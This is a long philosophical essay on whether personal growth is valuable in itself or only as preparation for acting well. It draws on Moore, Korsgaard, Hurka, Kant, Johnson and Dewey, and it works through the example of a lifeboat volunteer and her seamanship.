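# Is personal growth valuable in itself or as preparation for acting well?

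## What it means to value growth for itself or as a means

Personal growth is a lasting improvement in a person's abilities, understanding or character. People pursue it by studying, training, practising a craft or trying to break a bad habit. Some philosophers hold that growth is good in itself, while others hold that it is good because it prepares people to act well when something important depends on them. The two views recommend much the same behaviour in ordinary life, so distinguishing them usually requires a less common case.

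A volunteer on a lifeboat crew practises every week, launching the boat, lifting a dummy out of the water and steering at night with the waves behind her. The coastguard calls her out perhaps three times a year, and if someone asks why she practises, she will probably mention those call-outs. If she knew that nobody would ever need rescuing again, she might say she had no reason left to practise. She might instead say that she would miss the crew, or that the drills keep her fit. Or she might say that handling a boat well in rough water is a fine thing to be able to do, whether or not anyone needs it. Only this last reply clearly treats her skill as worth having for itself, since the reply about fitness just replaces one useful effect with another.

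### Terminal, instrumental and constitutive value

Something has *terminal value* if it is worth having for its own sake, and *instrumental value* if it is worth having because of what it brings about. Philosophers more often say "final" or "intrinsic" than "terminal". *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value*, a short reference entry on the online Effective Altruism Forum, treats "terminal" and "intrinsic" as synonyms, which causes some trouble, discussed below.

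The usual way to explain the difference is to keep asking why something is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses the example of helping people in need. Helping is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good because it pleases them. Eventually the person answering has to say that something just is good. Asked the same question, the volunteer might say that she practises so that she can bring the boat alongside a sinking trawler, and that she wants to do that so that the crew will live. Someone who values growth for itself is at least sometimes willing to stop at the skill, while someone who values it only as a means always needs a further reason.

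According to the encyclopedia's entry, if A is good because of B, and so on down to Z, only Z adds any value to the world. If people could get from A to Z without some of the steps between, the world would be no worse. So if seamanship is valuable only because it saves lives, and a new helicopter can save all the same lives, nothing of value is lost when seamanship disappears. Anyone who thinks something would be missing must believe that the skill also had some other kind of value.

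However, a thing can be good for the opportunity it provides even when nobody takes it, so the rarity of the calls doesn't mean that the volunteer must be practising for the sake of practice. The encyclopedia's example is a house lent to a struggling artist, who then wastes the year. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, notes that penicillin had instrumental value for thousands of years before anyone discovered what it could do. Likewise, the volunteer's readiness was worth having through a season with no calls, because one might have come. How much it was worth depends on the odds and the stakes, which a simple numerical model of training can express.

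*Constitutive value* is the value a thing has as a part of something good. When the volunteer judges that a tow line is about to snap and eases off the throttle, her judgement helps cause the trawler's survival. It is also part of what makes the rescue a good piece of seamanship, as a verse is part of a song. Many philosophers write as if means and ends were the only categories; the encyclopedia calls this an error and suggests that the relation of part to whole is one of the things left out. Constitutive value resembles instrumental value in that the part gets its value from something larger. But a means is replaceable in a way that a part is not. Under different laws of nature the trawler's crew might survive without a lifeboat, but a skilful rescue would still require skill.

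A part can also contribute more value to a whole than it has by itself. In *Principia Ethica*, first published in 1903, the English philosopher Moore (1959) called such wholes organic unities. His example was the awareness of a beautiful object, which he thought very valuable even though awareness alone, or the object alone, has little or no value. Similarly, the volunteer's skill may have modest worth alone but great worth as a part of acting well.

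### Korsgaard's two distinctions

The philosopher Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that the usual contrast between "intrinsic" and "instrumental" value mixes up two distinctions. The first is between valuing a thing as an end, for its own sake, and valuing it as a means. The second is between intrinsically good things, which have their value in themselves, and extrinsically good things, which get their value from some other source. If we treat the two distinctions as one, anything whose goodness depends on its being pleasant seems to be a mere means to pleasure.

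Once we separate the contrasts, a thing can be extrinsically good and still be an end. Korsgaard's examples were luxurious instruments, such as a beautifully enamelled frying pan. The owner treasures the pan itself and would not happily trade it for an ugly one that fried equally well. Yet she treasures it on the condition that it is useful, and she would feel differently about an enamelled object that had nothing to do with cooking. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) examine and accept the general claim behind such cases, that some things are valuable for their own sake without being intrinsically valuable.

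The lifeboat volunteer may value her seamanship for its own sake, but only on the condition that the sea is dangerous. If the danger went, she would stop caring about the skill, much as someone might stop caring about a fine pan in a world without food. The safe-sea question is a good place to begin, but she could answer that nothing would be left, and hand in her drysuit, without having seen her skill as a mere means all along.

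Some philosophers resist this description. W. D. Ross, for one, would say that the value lies in the fact that the pan plays a certain role in someone's life, and that the pan itself has only derived value. A follower of Ross would likewise say that the good thing is the volunteer's being ready for a real danger, and that her ability considered apart from any danger was never the good thing. Ross's description lets "intrinsic" and "for its own sake" apply to the same things, but it doesn't seem to make much difference to whether she has lost something when the sea becomes safe.

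Langton broadly accepts Korsgaard's proposal but amends its details. She imagines a man who values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage. He values it neither for itself nor for its effects, so the distinction between ends and means doesn't cover his case. Langton therefore treats instrumental valuing as just one way of valuing a thing for the sake of something else. The volunteer might value her knots the way this man values his ring if her father taught her to tie them.

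Langton also allows that a single thing can be valuable, and valued, in many of these ways at once. The volunteer's seamanship can save lives, form part of a rescue done well, connect her with her father, and be worth having for itself. Growth could therefore be valuable both in itself and as preparation. The dispute is about whether it has any value beyond that of everything it prepares people to do.

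### Having a capacity, gaining it, exercising it

So far this report has used "growth" and "skill" interchangeably, but they should be kept separate. A *capacity* is an ability or trait that a person has at a given time, whether or not she is using it. Gaining a capacity is a change that takes weeks or years. *Exercise* is the use of a capacity. People use "growth" loosely for all three, but a person may value one without caring much about the others.

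Suppose someone offers the volunteer a pill that will safely give her, overnight, all the seamanship she would gain from ten more years of drills. If she takes it gladly and feels she has missed nothing, then she values the skill and was only putting up with the learning. If she hesitates, perhaps the learning mattered to her too. A crewmate might refuse the pill because he comes to drills to get better at something difficult, and would be just as happy getting better at chess. Another might have stopped improving years ago and not mind, because what he loves is driving the boat through surf.

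The volunteer uses her skill in both drills and rescues. She can, without contradiction, want to be able to carry out a rescue and hope never to do so, because a rescue means that somebody is in danger of drowning. If the sea were safe, she would keep her ability for a while and could still improve it and use it in drills, but she would no longer use it in real rescues. Anyone arguing that growth is valuable in itself should specify whether they mean having an ability, improving it, using it in practice, or using it when it is needed. A good argument for the value of driving a boat well does not show that the ability has any value while she is asleep.

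### The isolation test

Moore proposed a way of finding out what is good for its own sake: imagine the thing existing in complete isolation and ask whether its existence would be good. He used the method against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in this way. Hedonism implies that a world containing nothing but pleasure is better than a world with slightly less pleasure that also contains knowledge, love, the enjoyment of beauty and moral qualities. Moore found that absurd. (A convinced hedonist need not agree, of course. The test draws out people's judgements and cannot make them uniform.)

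The test is peculiar when applied literally to seamanship, because we would have to imagine the skill without a boat or a sea. In the practical version, we imagine a person who has the skill and ask whether it would still be worth having if it never had any effects.

The main weakness is that readers tend to imagine the effects they were asked to set aside. A reader who imagines the volunteer on her safe coast, still able to bring a boat through surf, probably also imagines effects of that skill, such as her confidence, her pride, the crew's liking for her and a calm that would be useful in a house fire. The reader may also not fully believe that the sea is safe, and may still be thinking of the storm that the example has ruled out. And everyone who considers the case learned to admire competence in a world where it saves lives, so they may well go on admiring it when the example removes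 that reason. A "yes" is therefore weak evidence that the skill has terminal value.

Comparing two people is a better test than picturing one. Suppose two retired volunteers live on the same safe coast and are equally happy, healthy and popular, but only the first could still take the boat out through surf. Neither will ever go out again, and no one, including them, will ever find out which of them has kept the skill. Is the first any better off for having it? Many readers will feel much less sure here than they did about the volunteer and her drysuit, which suggests that some of their earlier confidence came from the effects of growth. The comparison still depends on readers keeping strictly to the terms of the case, which people are not very good at doing.

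The test can also go wrong in the other direction, since a skill can fail it without being merely a means. The test is suited to finding value that depends only on what a thing is like in itself. A skill that, like the frying pan, is worth having for its own sake only if it is useful will fail the test, and so may a skill whose value lies in being part of a good rescue.

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm tried to give the idea a firmer basis. Roughly, he first proposed that a state of affairs is intrinsically good if its goodness could be all the goodness there is in the world. Eva Bodanszky and Earl Conee showed that the details of this proposal did not work. Chisholm then asked instead what attitude it would be fitting to have toward a state of affairs if one contemplated it as such, leaving aside its circumstances and consequences. This removes the need to imagine a skill existing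 alone in an empty universe. But it does little to keep the skill's effects from influencing the judgment, because the person contemplating it still has to set them aside.

*British Ethical Theorists 0015* (2019), a blog post on Moore's method, argues that nothing has value in isolation, because a thing's value always depends on how it relates to someone's desires. The post still finds the test helpful. That seems reasonable, since a volunteer who imagines the safe sea and finds that she still wants to practise has learned something about what she wants, even if nothing about what is good.

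### What is good, what people value, what to aim at

Whether people want to grow and whether growth is good are different questions, and much of the confusion about growth comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to the other. Moore complained about writers on ethics who reported how people use the word "good", or which actions people approve of, when their readers wanted to know what *is* good. In his best-known argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* explains it, we can grant that a thing is pleasant and still sensibly ask whether it is good. We can likewise grant that people want to grow and still ask whether growth is good. Some philosophers dismiss Moore's argument as a crude fallacy, so it does not prove that the two questions have independent answers, but it does give a reason to ask them separately.

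Langton discusses a sad example of the difference between valuing something and its being good. In 1791 Maria von Herbert, a young reader of Immanuel Kant, wrote to him in despair after a love affair had failed. In a second letter she told him that she had given up studying the sciences and the arts. She did not think she had the genius to add anything to them, and "for myself, there's no need to know them". She had looked for an instrumental or a terminal reason to study and found neither. Langton takes the letters to be a study in depression. Study may still have been good for von Herbert even though she did not value it when she wrote them. Langton's miser makes the opposite mistake, because he values money for its own sake when it is good only for what it buys.

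Some theories tie the two questions together. In *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, Korsgaard calls theories subjectivist if they identify good ends by reference to a psychological state such as desire or pleasure. On these theories, evidence about what people want bears directly on what is good, but on Moore's theory it does not.

Being good for someone is not obviously the same as being good. The encyclopedia's entry on value gives the example of a villain whose health is good for him, though we might deny that it is a good thing. Similarly, a smuggler's growth into a superb seaman might be good for him without being a good thing. Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, gives priority to goodness for someone and defends the view that whatever is good must be good for somebody. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), a philosophy blog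 post, suggests asking for whose sake we ultimately value anything that we value for itself. With growth, the natural answer is the person who grows. Perfectionism, the view that developing and exercising human capacities is good in itself, is easier to believe as a claim about what makes a person's life go well for them than as a claim that the world needs more of those capacities.

Whether something is good in itself is also a separate question from whether a person should aim at it. Suppose that exercising a hard-won skill is one of the best things in the volunteer's life. During a rescue, she should still attend to the man in the water rather than to the quality of her boat handling. On an ordinary day, looking after a sick parent can matter more than the drill without making the drill worthless. A person can even have reasons to value a thing that don't depend on its being good. In a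 much-debated example, a demon threatens to torture you unless you value him for his own sake. The threat gives you a strong reason to try, but it doesn't make the demon any better.

Anyone who specifies human values for an AI system has to take a position on this question, if only by default. A reward function, the rule that scores outcomes for a learning system and so determines what it optimizes for, either gives weight to people's growth or leaves it out. If the rule counts only lives saved, replacing the volunteer with a machine that rescues equally well doesn't lower the score. But if her skill had terminal or constitutive value, the replacement causes a loss that the score omits and that a survey of what people say they want may not reveal.

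## Arguments that developed capacities are good in themselves

### Mill's automatons

In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined automatons in human form that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try lawsuits, and even put up churches and say prayers. Mill thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for these automatons, even the people of his own day, whom he considered poor specimens of what human beings could become. He wrote that what people do is important, but so is "what manner of men they are that do it".

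Mill's thought experiment works as an isolation test, and in one way it improves on Moore's, because readers don't have to imagine any effects away. Machines build the same houses and grow the same corn that people would, so a reader who still prefers the world with people in it must care about something besides houses and corn.

But the exchange also removes the people themselves, with their pleasures and friendships, so their capacities need not be the valuable thing that is lost. A hedonist who thinks skill and judgement worthless in themselves would refuse the exchange too, since the automatons presumably enjoy nothing. Mill was an unusual kind of hedonist. In *Utilitarianism* he held that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things desirable as ends, so we can't assume that he counted the loss of people's capacities separately from the loss of their happiness.

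To isolate the capacities, we would have to keep the people, keep them equally happy, and hand over only their work. That would return us to the case of the two retired volunteers on the safe coast, which raises a much harder question than Mill's.

The example also fails to separate several ways in which a person can matter to a result. An automaton can build a real house, but if it recites a prayer, the result is arguably not a prayer, because praying takes somebody who means it. The person is part of the prayer, so replacing the person looks like a constitutive loss. The surrounding pages are mostly about people who choose their own plan of life instead of copying their neighbours. Since the automatons are perfectly competent, Mill probably objected to their lack of choice and character, which makes the example a weak guide to the value of a skill such as boat handling. He also did not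 rely on the example alone. Later in the chapter, he tried to persuade readers who care nothing for self-development that developed people are useful to everyone else.

### Hurka's perfectionism

Just after the passage about automatons, Mill compared human nature to a tree that has to grow according to its own inward forces. Perfectionists try to turn that picture into a theory. The best-known modern attempt is the philosopher Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993). According to *Perfection and Success* (von Kriegstein 2024), theories of this type have three parts: a principle about value, an account of which capacities are central to human nature, and an account of what it is to develop and exercise them.

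The principle is that it is good for human beings to develop and exercise the capacities central to their nature. Hurka would drop "for human beings", because he distrusts the idea of being good *for* someone and prefers to speak of what is simply good. Nobody derives this principle from biology. It is the theory's one evaluative premise, and in the purest version everything else is a description of what people are like. Much of the theory's appeal is that, if it worked, a single principle and some facts about human beings would explain why knowledge, achievement and much else are worth having.

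The capacities that belong to human nature can't simply be those that only humans have. Bernard Williams pointed out that, by this standard, we should spend our time making fire, or having sex without regard to season. Gilabert, in *Perfectionism and Dignity*, adds that humans may be the only creatures who deliberately torment each other psychologically, and nobody thinks that developing this ability is good in itself. The standard would also exclude reasoning if we discovered beings on another planet who could reason as we do, but we would hardly conclude that reasoning had stopped being good for us.

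Hurka looks instead for essential properties, which a being must have to be human, just as a substance must have atomic number 79 to be gold. This too lets in some trivial properties, such as Gilabert's example of the ability to block the sun from somebody's view. Hurka therefore counts only the essential properties that humans have because they are living things, which rules out anything we share with a boulder. He ends up with certain physical capacities, theoretical rationality (the capacity to form beliefs for reasons) and practical rationality (the capacity to form and carry out intentions for reasons).

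Hurka measures how far someone has developed her rationality by formal features of her beliefs and aims, so that the measure does not favour one subject matter over another. One feature is extent, which is how much space and time, and how many things, a belief or an aim covers. The other is organisation, which is how far some beliefs explain others, or some aims serve others, in a hierarchy. A volunteer who has memorised the tide tables for one harbour has many true beliefs, but a crewmate who understands how the moon and the shape of the seabed produce those tides has beliefs that cover more of the world and are better organised. Similarly, bringing in a helicopter and a second boat before the tide falls takes more practical rationality than pulling a single lever, even if the lever would save as many people.

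On Hurka's account, extensive, well-organised knowledge is good because it develops theoretical rationality to a high degree, and theoretical rationality is essential to humans. He is more tentative than this, and treats knowledge as the most valuable of several plausible readings of what theoretical rationality amounts to. The argument does not depend on usefulness, so the crewmate's understanding of tides would be worth having even if nobody ever went to sea. It does not depend on morality either. Hurka rejects the traditional view that perfecting oneself necessarily involves acting well toward others, so a smuggler's night run could have as much of this value as an equally complicated rescue. That result follows from separating the value of a capacity from what is at stake when someone uses it, though many readers will dislike it.

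In a related objection, Von Kriegstein imagines two equally strong candidates who apply to the same university in successive years. The first gets in, but the second is rejected because the university gave an unusual number of places to rowers that year. Only the first applicant achieved something, but both developed and exercised their capacities equally well. So if achievement is better than competent failure, as most people think, perfectionism does not explain why. The same problem arises for knowledge, because a careful thinker with misleading evidence can exercise her reason perfectly and still form a false belief.

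Some perfectionists, including George Sher and Gwen Bradford, answer that our capacities have built-in goals. Theoretical rationality aims at truth, so a person who reaches the truth has exercised it more fully than one who misses. Von Kriegstein accepts that reasoning aims at truth but doubts that reaching it shows the capacity was better exercised, and the example of the applicants seems to support him. He thinks perfectionists would do better to accept that success adds nothing of the kind of value they are interested in. That seems acceptable if the question is only about capacities. It would mean that the volunteer's seamanship was worth as much on a night when she searched faultlessly and found nobody as on a night when she saved a life, and that the life saved was a further good.

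Not all perfectionists appeal to human nature. Hurka's encyclopedia entry *Perfectionism* (2021) distinguishes a narrow version, which is based on human nature, from a broad version, which simply lists objective goods such as knowledge, moral virtue, aesthetic appreciation and the achievement of difficult goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) draws the same distinction and says that defenders of the narrow version still need an account of human nature that gives plausible results and explains them. Defenders of the broad version avoid that task but have to explain why some things are on the list and others are not.

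The choice also affects how much development is enough. If the goal is to develop human nature, an extraordinarily gifted person who stops at a modest level has fallen short. A gifted rescue volunteer who settles for competence has missed something good, even if no rescue will ever require more. If the goal is a successful life containing certain goods, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a person may need only a sufficient amount of friendship, knowledge and aesthetic experience. In that case, the volunteer may not have missed anything her life needed.

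### Dorsey's critique and some repairs

The most damaging criticism of the human-nature version comes from the philosopher Dale Dorsey (2010), in *Three Arguments for Perfectionism*. He contends that if the best account of human nature conflicted with our considered judgements about what makes a life go well, we would keep the judgements, however convincing the account was. This is easy to believe. If a metaphysician persuaded us that theoretical rationality is not essential to humans, hardly anyone would decide that there was less point in understanding the tides, and if she persuaded us that cruelty is essential, nobody would take up cruelty in order to live better.

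If Dorsey is right, we already believe that knowledge is good, and we accept or reject accounts of human nature according to whether they fit that belief, so the belief doesn't rest on human nature. Perfectionists can keep adjusting their account until it includes knowledge and excludes cruelty. But then they can't offer its fit with our beliefs as evidence for perfectionism, because they adjusted the account to make it fit.

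Von Kriegstein generalises the point. Philosophers can defend the perfectionist principle directly, by giving reasons to believe it, or indirectly, by showing that it yields an attractive list of goods. Bradford, for instance, thinks perfectionism is superior mainly because it gives a unifying explanation of our good. Pleasure is a problem for the indirect defence, since most people think it is good for them and it isn't obviously the development of anything. A perfectionist can deny that pleasure as such is good, but this makes the list less attractive. She can say that pleasure is good for some other reason, as Hurka did when he later gave up pure perfectionism, but then the theory no longer unifies the list. Or she can find a central human capacity that pleasure happens to exercise, but then she is again fitting the theory to the list.

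This leaves the direct defence, which takes up the first part of Hurka's book. It starts from the idea that there is something good about living a fully human life, and then refines that idea. Many people find the idea somewhat appealing. Von Kriegstein finds it slightly appealing too, but he asks us to imagine learning that discriminating against outsiders is a central human capacity. He suspects that few people would be more confident in the perfectionist principle than in the judgement that such discrimination is not good in itself. A perfectionist may answer that Hurka's criteria would exclude this capacity. That may be true, but if we are relieved to hear it, we were evidently judging the criteria by their results.

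Gilabert gives the best reply to the charge of circularity. Critics complain that perfectionists use human nature to determine what is good while also using judgements about what is good to determine human nature. Gilabert answers that "determine" means different things in the two halves of the complaint. Our judgements about good lives are *evidence* of which capacities matter, while the capacities *explain* why those lives are good. This is no more circular than a doctor inferring measles from a rash that the measles caused.

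This removes the circularity, but human nature still seems unnecessary to the theory. Gilabert agrees and proposes to drop it. On his revised perfectionism, a person's life goes well when she develops and exercises her *valuable* capacities, whether or not other people or other animals have them. Fire-making and psychological torment are no longer a problem, because the theory doesn't have to count them as valuable. The theory also now covers human beings who lack some supposedly essential capacity. Gilabert connects valuable capacities with dignity, a status that people have because of such capacities and that others have reason to respect.

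Gilabert argues that valuable capacities need not belong to human nature by asking whether we might have reason to give ourselves new ones, such as the night vision of cats or the sonar of dolphins. A volunteer who has to find a man in dark water would certainly want both, but she would want them because they are useful. The example may support Gilabert's point about human nature, but it does little to show that these capacities have terminal value.

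The repair also gives up the explanation that traditional perfectionists promised of why certain capacities are good in themselves. Gilabert starts from the premise that they are and works out how people should live with them. This gives those who already accept the premise a more orderly view with fewer embarrassing implications, but it doesn't yet give a reason to accept the premise to someone who suspects that we admire seamanship only because it keeps people from drowning.

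Other philosophers would narrow the list differently, counting only the capacities people use in valuing things. On their view, a person flourishes when she values things coherently and appropriately and those things come about. This explains why making fires is good only for people who care about it. But it would also make seamanship good for the volunteer only if she values it for her own sake, so the crewmate who would be just as happy with chess gains nothing from being good with boats in particular.

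### Kant's duty to develop one's powers

Immanuel Kant began with duty, whereas perfectionists begin with what is good and then ask what people should do about it. The *Groundwork* (1785) describes a man with a talent that would make him useful for all sorts of purposes if he cultivated it. He is comfortably off, would rather enjoy himself, and wonders whether it would be wrong to neglect his talent. Kant's test is whether the man could will that everyone live by his principle. A world of idlers could exist (Kant thought, without good evidence, that the South Sea Islanders lived in one), but Kant held that a rational being could not will it. He argued that such a being necessarily wants its capacities developed because they serve it for all sorts of possible ends.

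Kant returned to the subject twelve years later in *The Metaphysics of Morals*. He argued that people have a duty to cultivate their powers of spirit, mind and body "as means to all kinds of possible ends", and that they owe it to themselves not to let those powers rust. On his account, each person may choose a craft, commerce or a learned profession, and develop some powers more than others to suit that choice.

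The phrase about means makes Kant sound as if he values growth purely as preparation, but in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, an English version of the introduction to that part of the same work, he says the duty is unconditional and holds regardless of the advantages that cultivation brings. How can people have a duty to acquire means if the duty doesn't depend on what the means will get them?

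Kant's answer is based on the power to set ends for oneself, which he thinks is distinctive of humanity. Animals have desires, but a person can decide to become a surgeon, or to cross the North Sea, and then organise years of her life around it. Anyone who takes this power seriously must also want to be able to achieve the ends she sets, and since she can't know in advance what they will be, she needs fairly general abilities. So each ability is valuable as a means, but the duty to have some abilities rests on respect for the person who may need them. The comfortable man therefore still has this duty even if he can prove that his talent would never make him better off.

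This unusual position doesn't fit neatly on either side of the dispute. Kant thinks that a person who has made herself fit for nothing has let herself down, even if nothing bad comes of it. He adds that people owe it to the worth of humanity in their own person to be useful members of the world, which makes even usefulness partly a matter of self-respect. But he does not say that seamanship is valuable in itself. If the sea became safe, the volunteer would have no duty to keep up her boat handling, provided that she kept up some other capacity.

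The philosopher Katja Vogt argues that for Kant the duty to cultivate one's non-moral capacities significantly limits what one owes to others, so it does not merely serve their needs. If she is right, a student may have a moral reason to spend some evenings studying mathematics instead of helping a neighbour.

In the *Groundwork*, Kant's argument depends partly on the idea that our capacities were given to us for a purpose, which a modern reader may not accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Obligations to Oneself* notes how many of Kant's arguments about such duties appeal to natural law, when he might have been expected to appeal to universal principles or to respect for free choice. The argument from setting ends is less open to this objection, but Kant still has to show that respecting a person's power to choose her own ends requires her to develop the abilities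 her choices may call for. Such respect might only require us not to damage or obstruct that power.

### Johnson on what people owe themselves

The philosopher Robert Johnson tries to supply that step in *Self-Improvement* (2011). He defends a non-derivative duty to develop one's natural, non-moral capacities, meaning a duty that doesn't follow from some other duty, such as the duty to help people. Baiasu's review of the book sets out the argument, beginning with the rival justifications that Johnson rejects.

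A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, can recommend self-improvement only when it produces the most good overall. Sometimes a person would do more good by developing someone else's talents. A perfectionist makes self-development the foundation of morality, so concern for others becomes secondary and obligations to them have to be forms of self-perfection, which they usually are not. This objection applies to perfectionists who tell each person to pursue her own perfection, but not to Hurka, who gives everyone the shared goal of developing all human beings. A virtue ethicist asks what a fully virtuous person would do, but on Johnson's account such a person is already fully developed and so has no disposition to develop herself. The virtue ethicist could perhaps reply that we should ask what a fully virtuous person would advise the rest of us to do.

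Johnson also rejects Kant's own first argument, which is about willing a world of idlers. He follows John Rawls's reading, on which I can't consistently will a world that would deprive me of the necessary means to my own happiness. If nobody ever made self-improvement a goal, people would still learn medicine to earn a living and boatbuilding because they wanted boats. I could get the help I need from them, so I can will this world without contradiction. At most, the test shows that I must want people to *have* abilities, not that they must care about developing them, and Johnson thinks the duty requires them to care. He thinks letting oneself go is wrong because it means not taking oneself seriously enough, and a person could make that mistake while picking up plenty of skills.

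Duties to oneself also raise an old puzzle. If I owe you money, you can release me from the debt. If I owe myself an hour of piano practice, I am both debtor and creditor, so it seems that I can release myself whenever I don't feel like practising, which makes this a strange sort of obligation. Johnson's solution is that the duty is to adopt self-improvement as a goal, and to develop some capacity or other, at some time and to some extent. I never owe myself this particular hour, so I have no claim to it that I could waive. He compares the duty to help people in need, which gives no needy person a right to any particular act of mine, and so no power to release me. Johnson says I can't waive the whole goal either, because morality requires it. This works only if there is such a duty, which he still has to establish.

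Johnson bases a duty of self-improvement on two versions of Kant's basic principle, one that forbids treating humanity merely as a means and one that requires people to act as members of a community of ends. People can't do anything on purpose without using their own rational nature, so they are always obligated not to treat it as a mere tool. Johnson argues that this obligation includes improving it.

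Baiasu admires Johnson's book but is puzzled by its rejection of Kant's first argument. Johnson's objection treats failing to make one's own development a goal as the failure that matters, yet this is not among the five ways he lists in which people can fail themselves. Baiasu also disputes the reasoning, which Johnson uses against deriving a duty to help others as well. Johnson claims that people with interlocking interests would help each other anyway. But Kant thought that nobody can say in advance what will make her happy, so nobody can know that other people's selfish plans will include the help she needs. She can rely on help only if others adopt her ends as a matter of principle. A similar reply seems possible for self-improvement. If people learned only what their current projects demanded, someone might later need an ability that nobody had acquired.

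If Baiasu's objection is right, Johnson's duty has one more justification, and Johnson is closer to Kant than he thinks. But the argument Baiasu wants to restore depends on people's need for one another's abilities, so it would bring the duty closer to the view of growth as preparation.

Even if Johnson's own argument succeeds, it does not show that developed capacities have terminal value. He calls his account Kantian because it does not base obligations on value. His argument would show that people have a reason to develop themselves that doesn't depend on any benefit. That would refute the view that the only reason to grow is to be ready for an emergency, but it would not show that a world with more skill in it is better.

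### Having a capacity and gaining it

Hurka's theory gives the volunteer no reason to refuse the pill that would give her ten years' worth of seamanship overnight. Development, in his theory, depends on the extent and organisation of the beliefs and aims a person has at a given time, however she came by them. If the pill leaves her with the same understanding of the sea as ten years of drills would, she is just as developed. The drills might still be valuable because learning itself exercises reason and, as Bradford's account of achievement emphasises, the will. But struggling with something difficult and getting no better at it also exercises both, so this doesn't show that improving has any value of its own. Anyone who thinks improving is valuable in itself, as the American philosopher John Dewey did, needs a further argument.

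There is also less support than there seems to be for the claim that merely having a capacity is good in itself. The perfectionist principle values developing capacities together with exercising them, and Aristotle, from whom the tradition descends, located the human good in activity. Gilabert comes closest to valuing possession itself when he says that a capacity is valuable if its owner would be worse off for losing it. But someone who loses a capacity ordinarily also loses the chance to use it, which could explain why they are worse off. The two retired volunteers will never use their capacities again, so a reader who sees no difference between their lives can still accept almost everything perfectionists say about exercising human powers.

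For Kant and Johnson, fulfilling the duty depends on the goal a person adopts. A man who becomes an excellent navigator by accident, without caring what he makes of himself, has not fulfilled the duty, but a woman who set out to learn navigation and fell ill before she got anywhere may have. Taking the pill doesn't obviously violate the duty. A volunteer who takes it because she is determined to make something of herself has adopted the goal that Johnson thinks she owes herself, and she can go on to develop other capacities afterward.

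## Whether improving is good apart from the level reached

The volunteer who hesitates to take the pill may think that getting better at handling a boat has value beyond that of being good at it. If she is right, a person who has reached her peak has lost something, even though she is as skilled as ever.

### Dewey on growth as an end

John Dewey thought that growth is itself an end, as Stitzlein (2016) explains in *Dewey on the Concept of Education as Growth*. He meant that growth is never complete and needs no purpose outside itself. People usually think of growth as having an end, such as when a child becomes an adult or a trainee can bring a boat alongside a wreck. In a passage from *Democracy and Education* (1916) that Ralston (2011) quotes in *A More Practical Pedagogical Ideal*, Dewey wrote that a living creature lives "as truly and positively at one stage as at another". On this view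 a child is more than an unfinished adult, and her learning already has value.

Dewey was mainly concerned with schools. Emerson and Ayim (1980), in *Dewey and Peirce on Curriculum and the Three R's*, say he gave little importance to the choice of subjects. He thought any subject from Greek to cooking could be valuable if it started pupils thinking, and that none was valuable in its own right. Hurka values the level a person has reached, but Dewey values the process of developing and treats geometry or seamanship as a means to it.

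Critics objected that growth can go in any direction. A man who becomes an expert burglar with practice has certainly grown, but hardly anyone would count this as a success for his education. Dewey discussed this case in *Experience and Education* (1938). He accepted that the man grows in efficiency as a burglar, but asked whether this helps or hinders his growth in general, by giving him opportunities to develop in new directions or closing them off. Dewey left the question to his readers, but he fairly clearly expected them to answer that it hinders. A burglar who has to hide from his neighbours, and who may spend years in prison, has cut himself off from much that he could have learned. Dewey concluded that development in one line counts as educational growth only if it leads to continuing growth.

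Dewey's answer is that growth is good when it leads to more growth, but Ayim doubts that this excludes a thief's growth. A thief could progress from petty theft to larger thefts and eventually to armed robbery. She could also study tax evasion seriously, so that her intellect grew along with her criminal skill. Dewey might reply that her moral growth has stopped, but then he would be judging her by a moral standard rather than by how much she keeps growing. Emerson, who is more sympathetic to Dewey, also finds his answer close to a tautology. A teacher may be able to use it to recognise good growth afterwards, but not to decide what to aim for.

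Dewey's test also has an odd consequence for people near death. Suppose the volunteer, in the last week of her life, finally understands why the tide turns early in her harbour. Her understanding can't lead to much further growth, so it seems to fail the test. Yet if growth is an end, the last step should be worth as much as any other. Dewey was writing about education, and most pupils have long lives ahead of them, so he may not have meant the test to cover this case.

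Richard Rorty thought Dewey's critics were wrong to ask for a criterion of growth, because a criterion would cut the future "down to the size of the present". Ralston finds the request reasonable and looks for an answer in four later books. Naoko Saito draws on Ralph Waldo Emerson, for whom perfection is moving from one state of the self to the next. This explains how growth can do without a final goal but, as Ralston points out, doesn't show concretely what a classroom that promoted it would be like. Stephen Fishman and Lucille McCarthy connect growth with hope, which keeps people trying when a task is daunting, but hope can also keep a burglar trying. James Scott Johnston connects growth with habits of inquiry, which people can judge by whether they help with later problems. That gives teachers something to work towards, but a thief who gets better at finding out which houses are empty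 has also improved her habits of inquiry.

Dewey's biographer Alan Ryan thinks Dewey found his criterion in democracy. That criterion probably excludes the burglar, but only by bringing in a value other than growth.

None of this shows that growth is valuable only as a means. Like Korsgaard's frying pan, growth might be worth having for its own sake, provided that a person is growing in something worth being good at. This position is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up Dewey's claim that growth needs nothing beyond itself.

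### Two lives with the same total

Dewey gives no way to weigh the value of improving against the value of the level reached. Philosophers who write about the shape of a life try to separate the two by comparing lives that contain the same amount of good in a different order. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) describes two such lives. One begins with deprivation and a troubled youth and ends with success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in disaster and misery. Velleman thinks most people would consider the first life better even if every moment in one had an equally good counterpart in the other.

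If only the total mattered, he argues, each happy year would be like money in the bank. Someone who had read the first few chapters of a biography could say that its subject was already fifteen years ahead, whatever happened later. But we don't read biographies this way. The philosopher Larry Temkin adds that, if only totals counted, making the last years of the falling life very slightly less miserable would make it the better of the two. Cahn and Vitrano (2025) hold that a good life consists of finding happiness while acting morally. In *The Trajectory of a Life*, they note that teachers often present the preference for rising lives as a definitive objection to this view.

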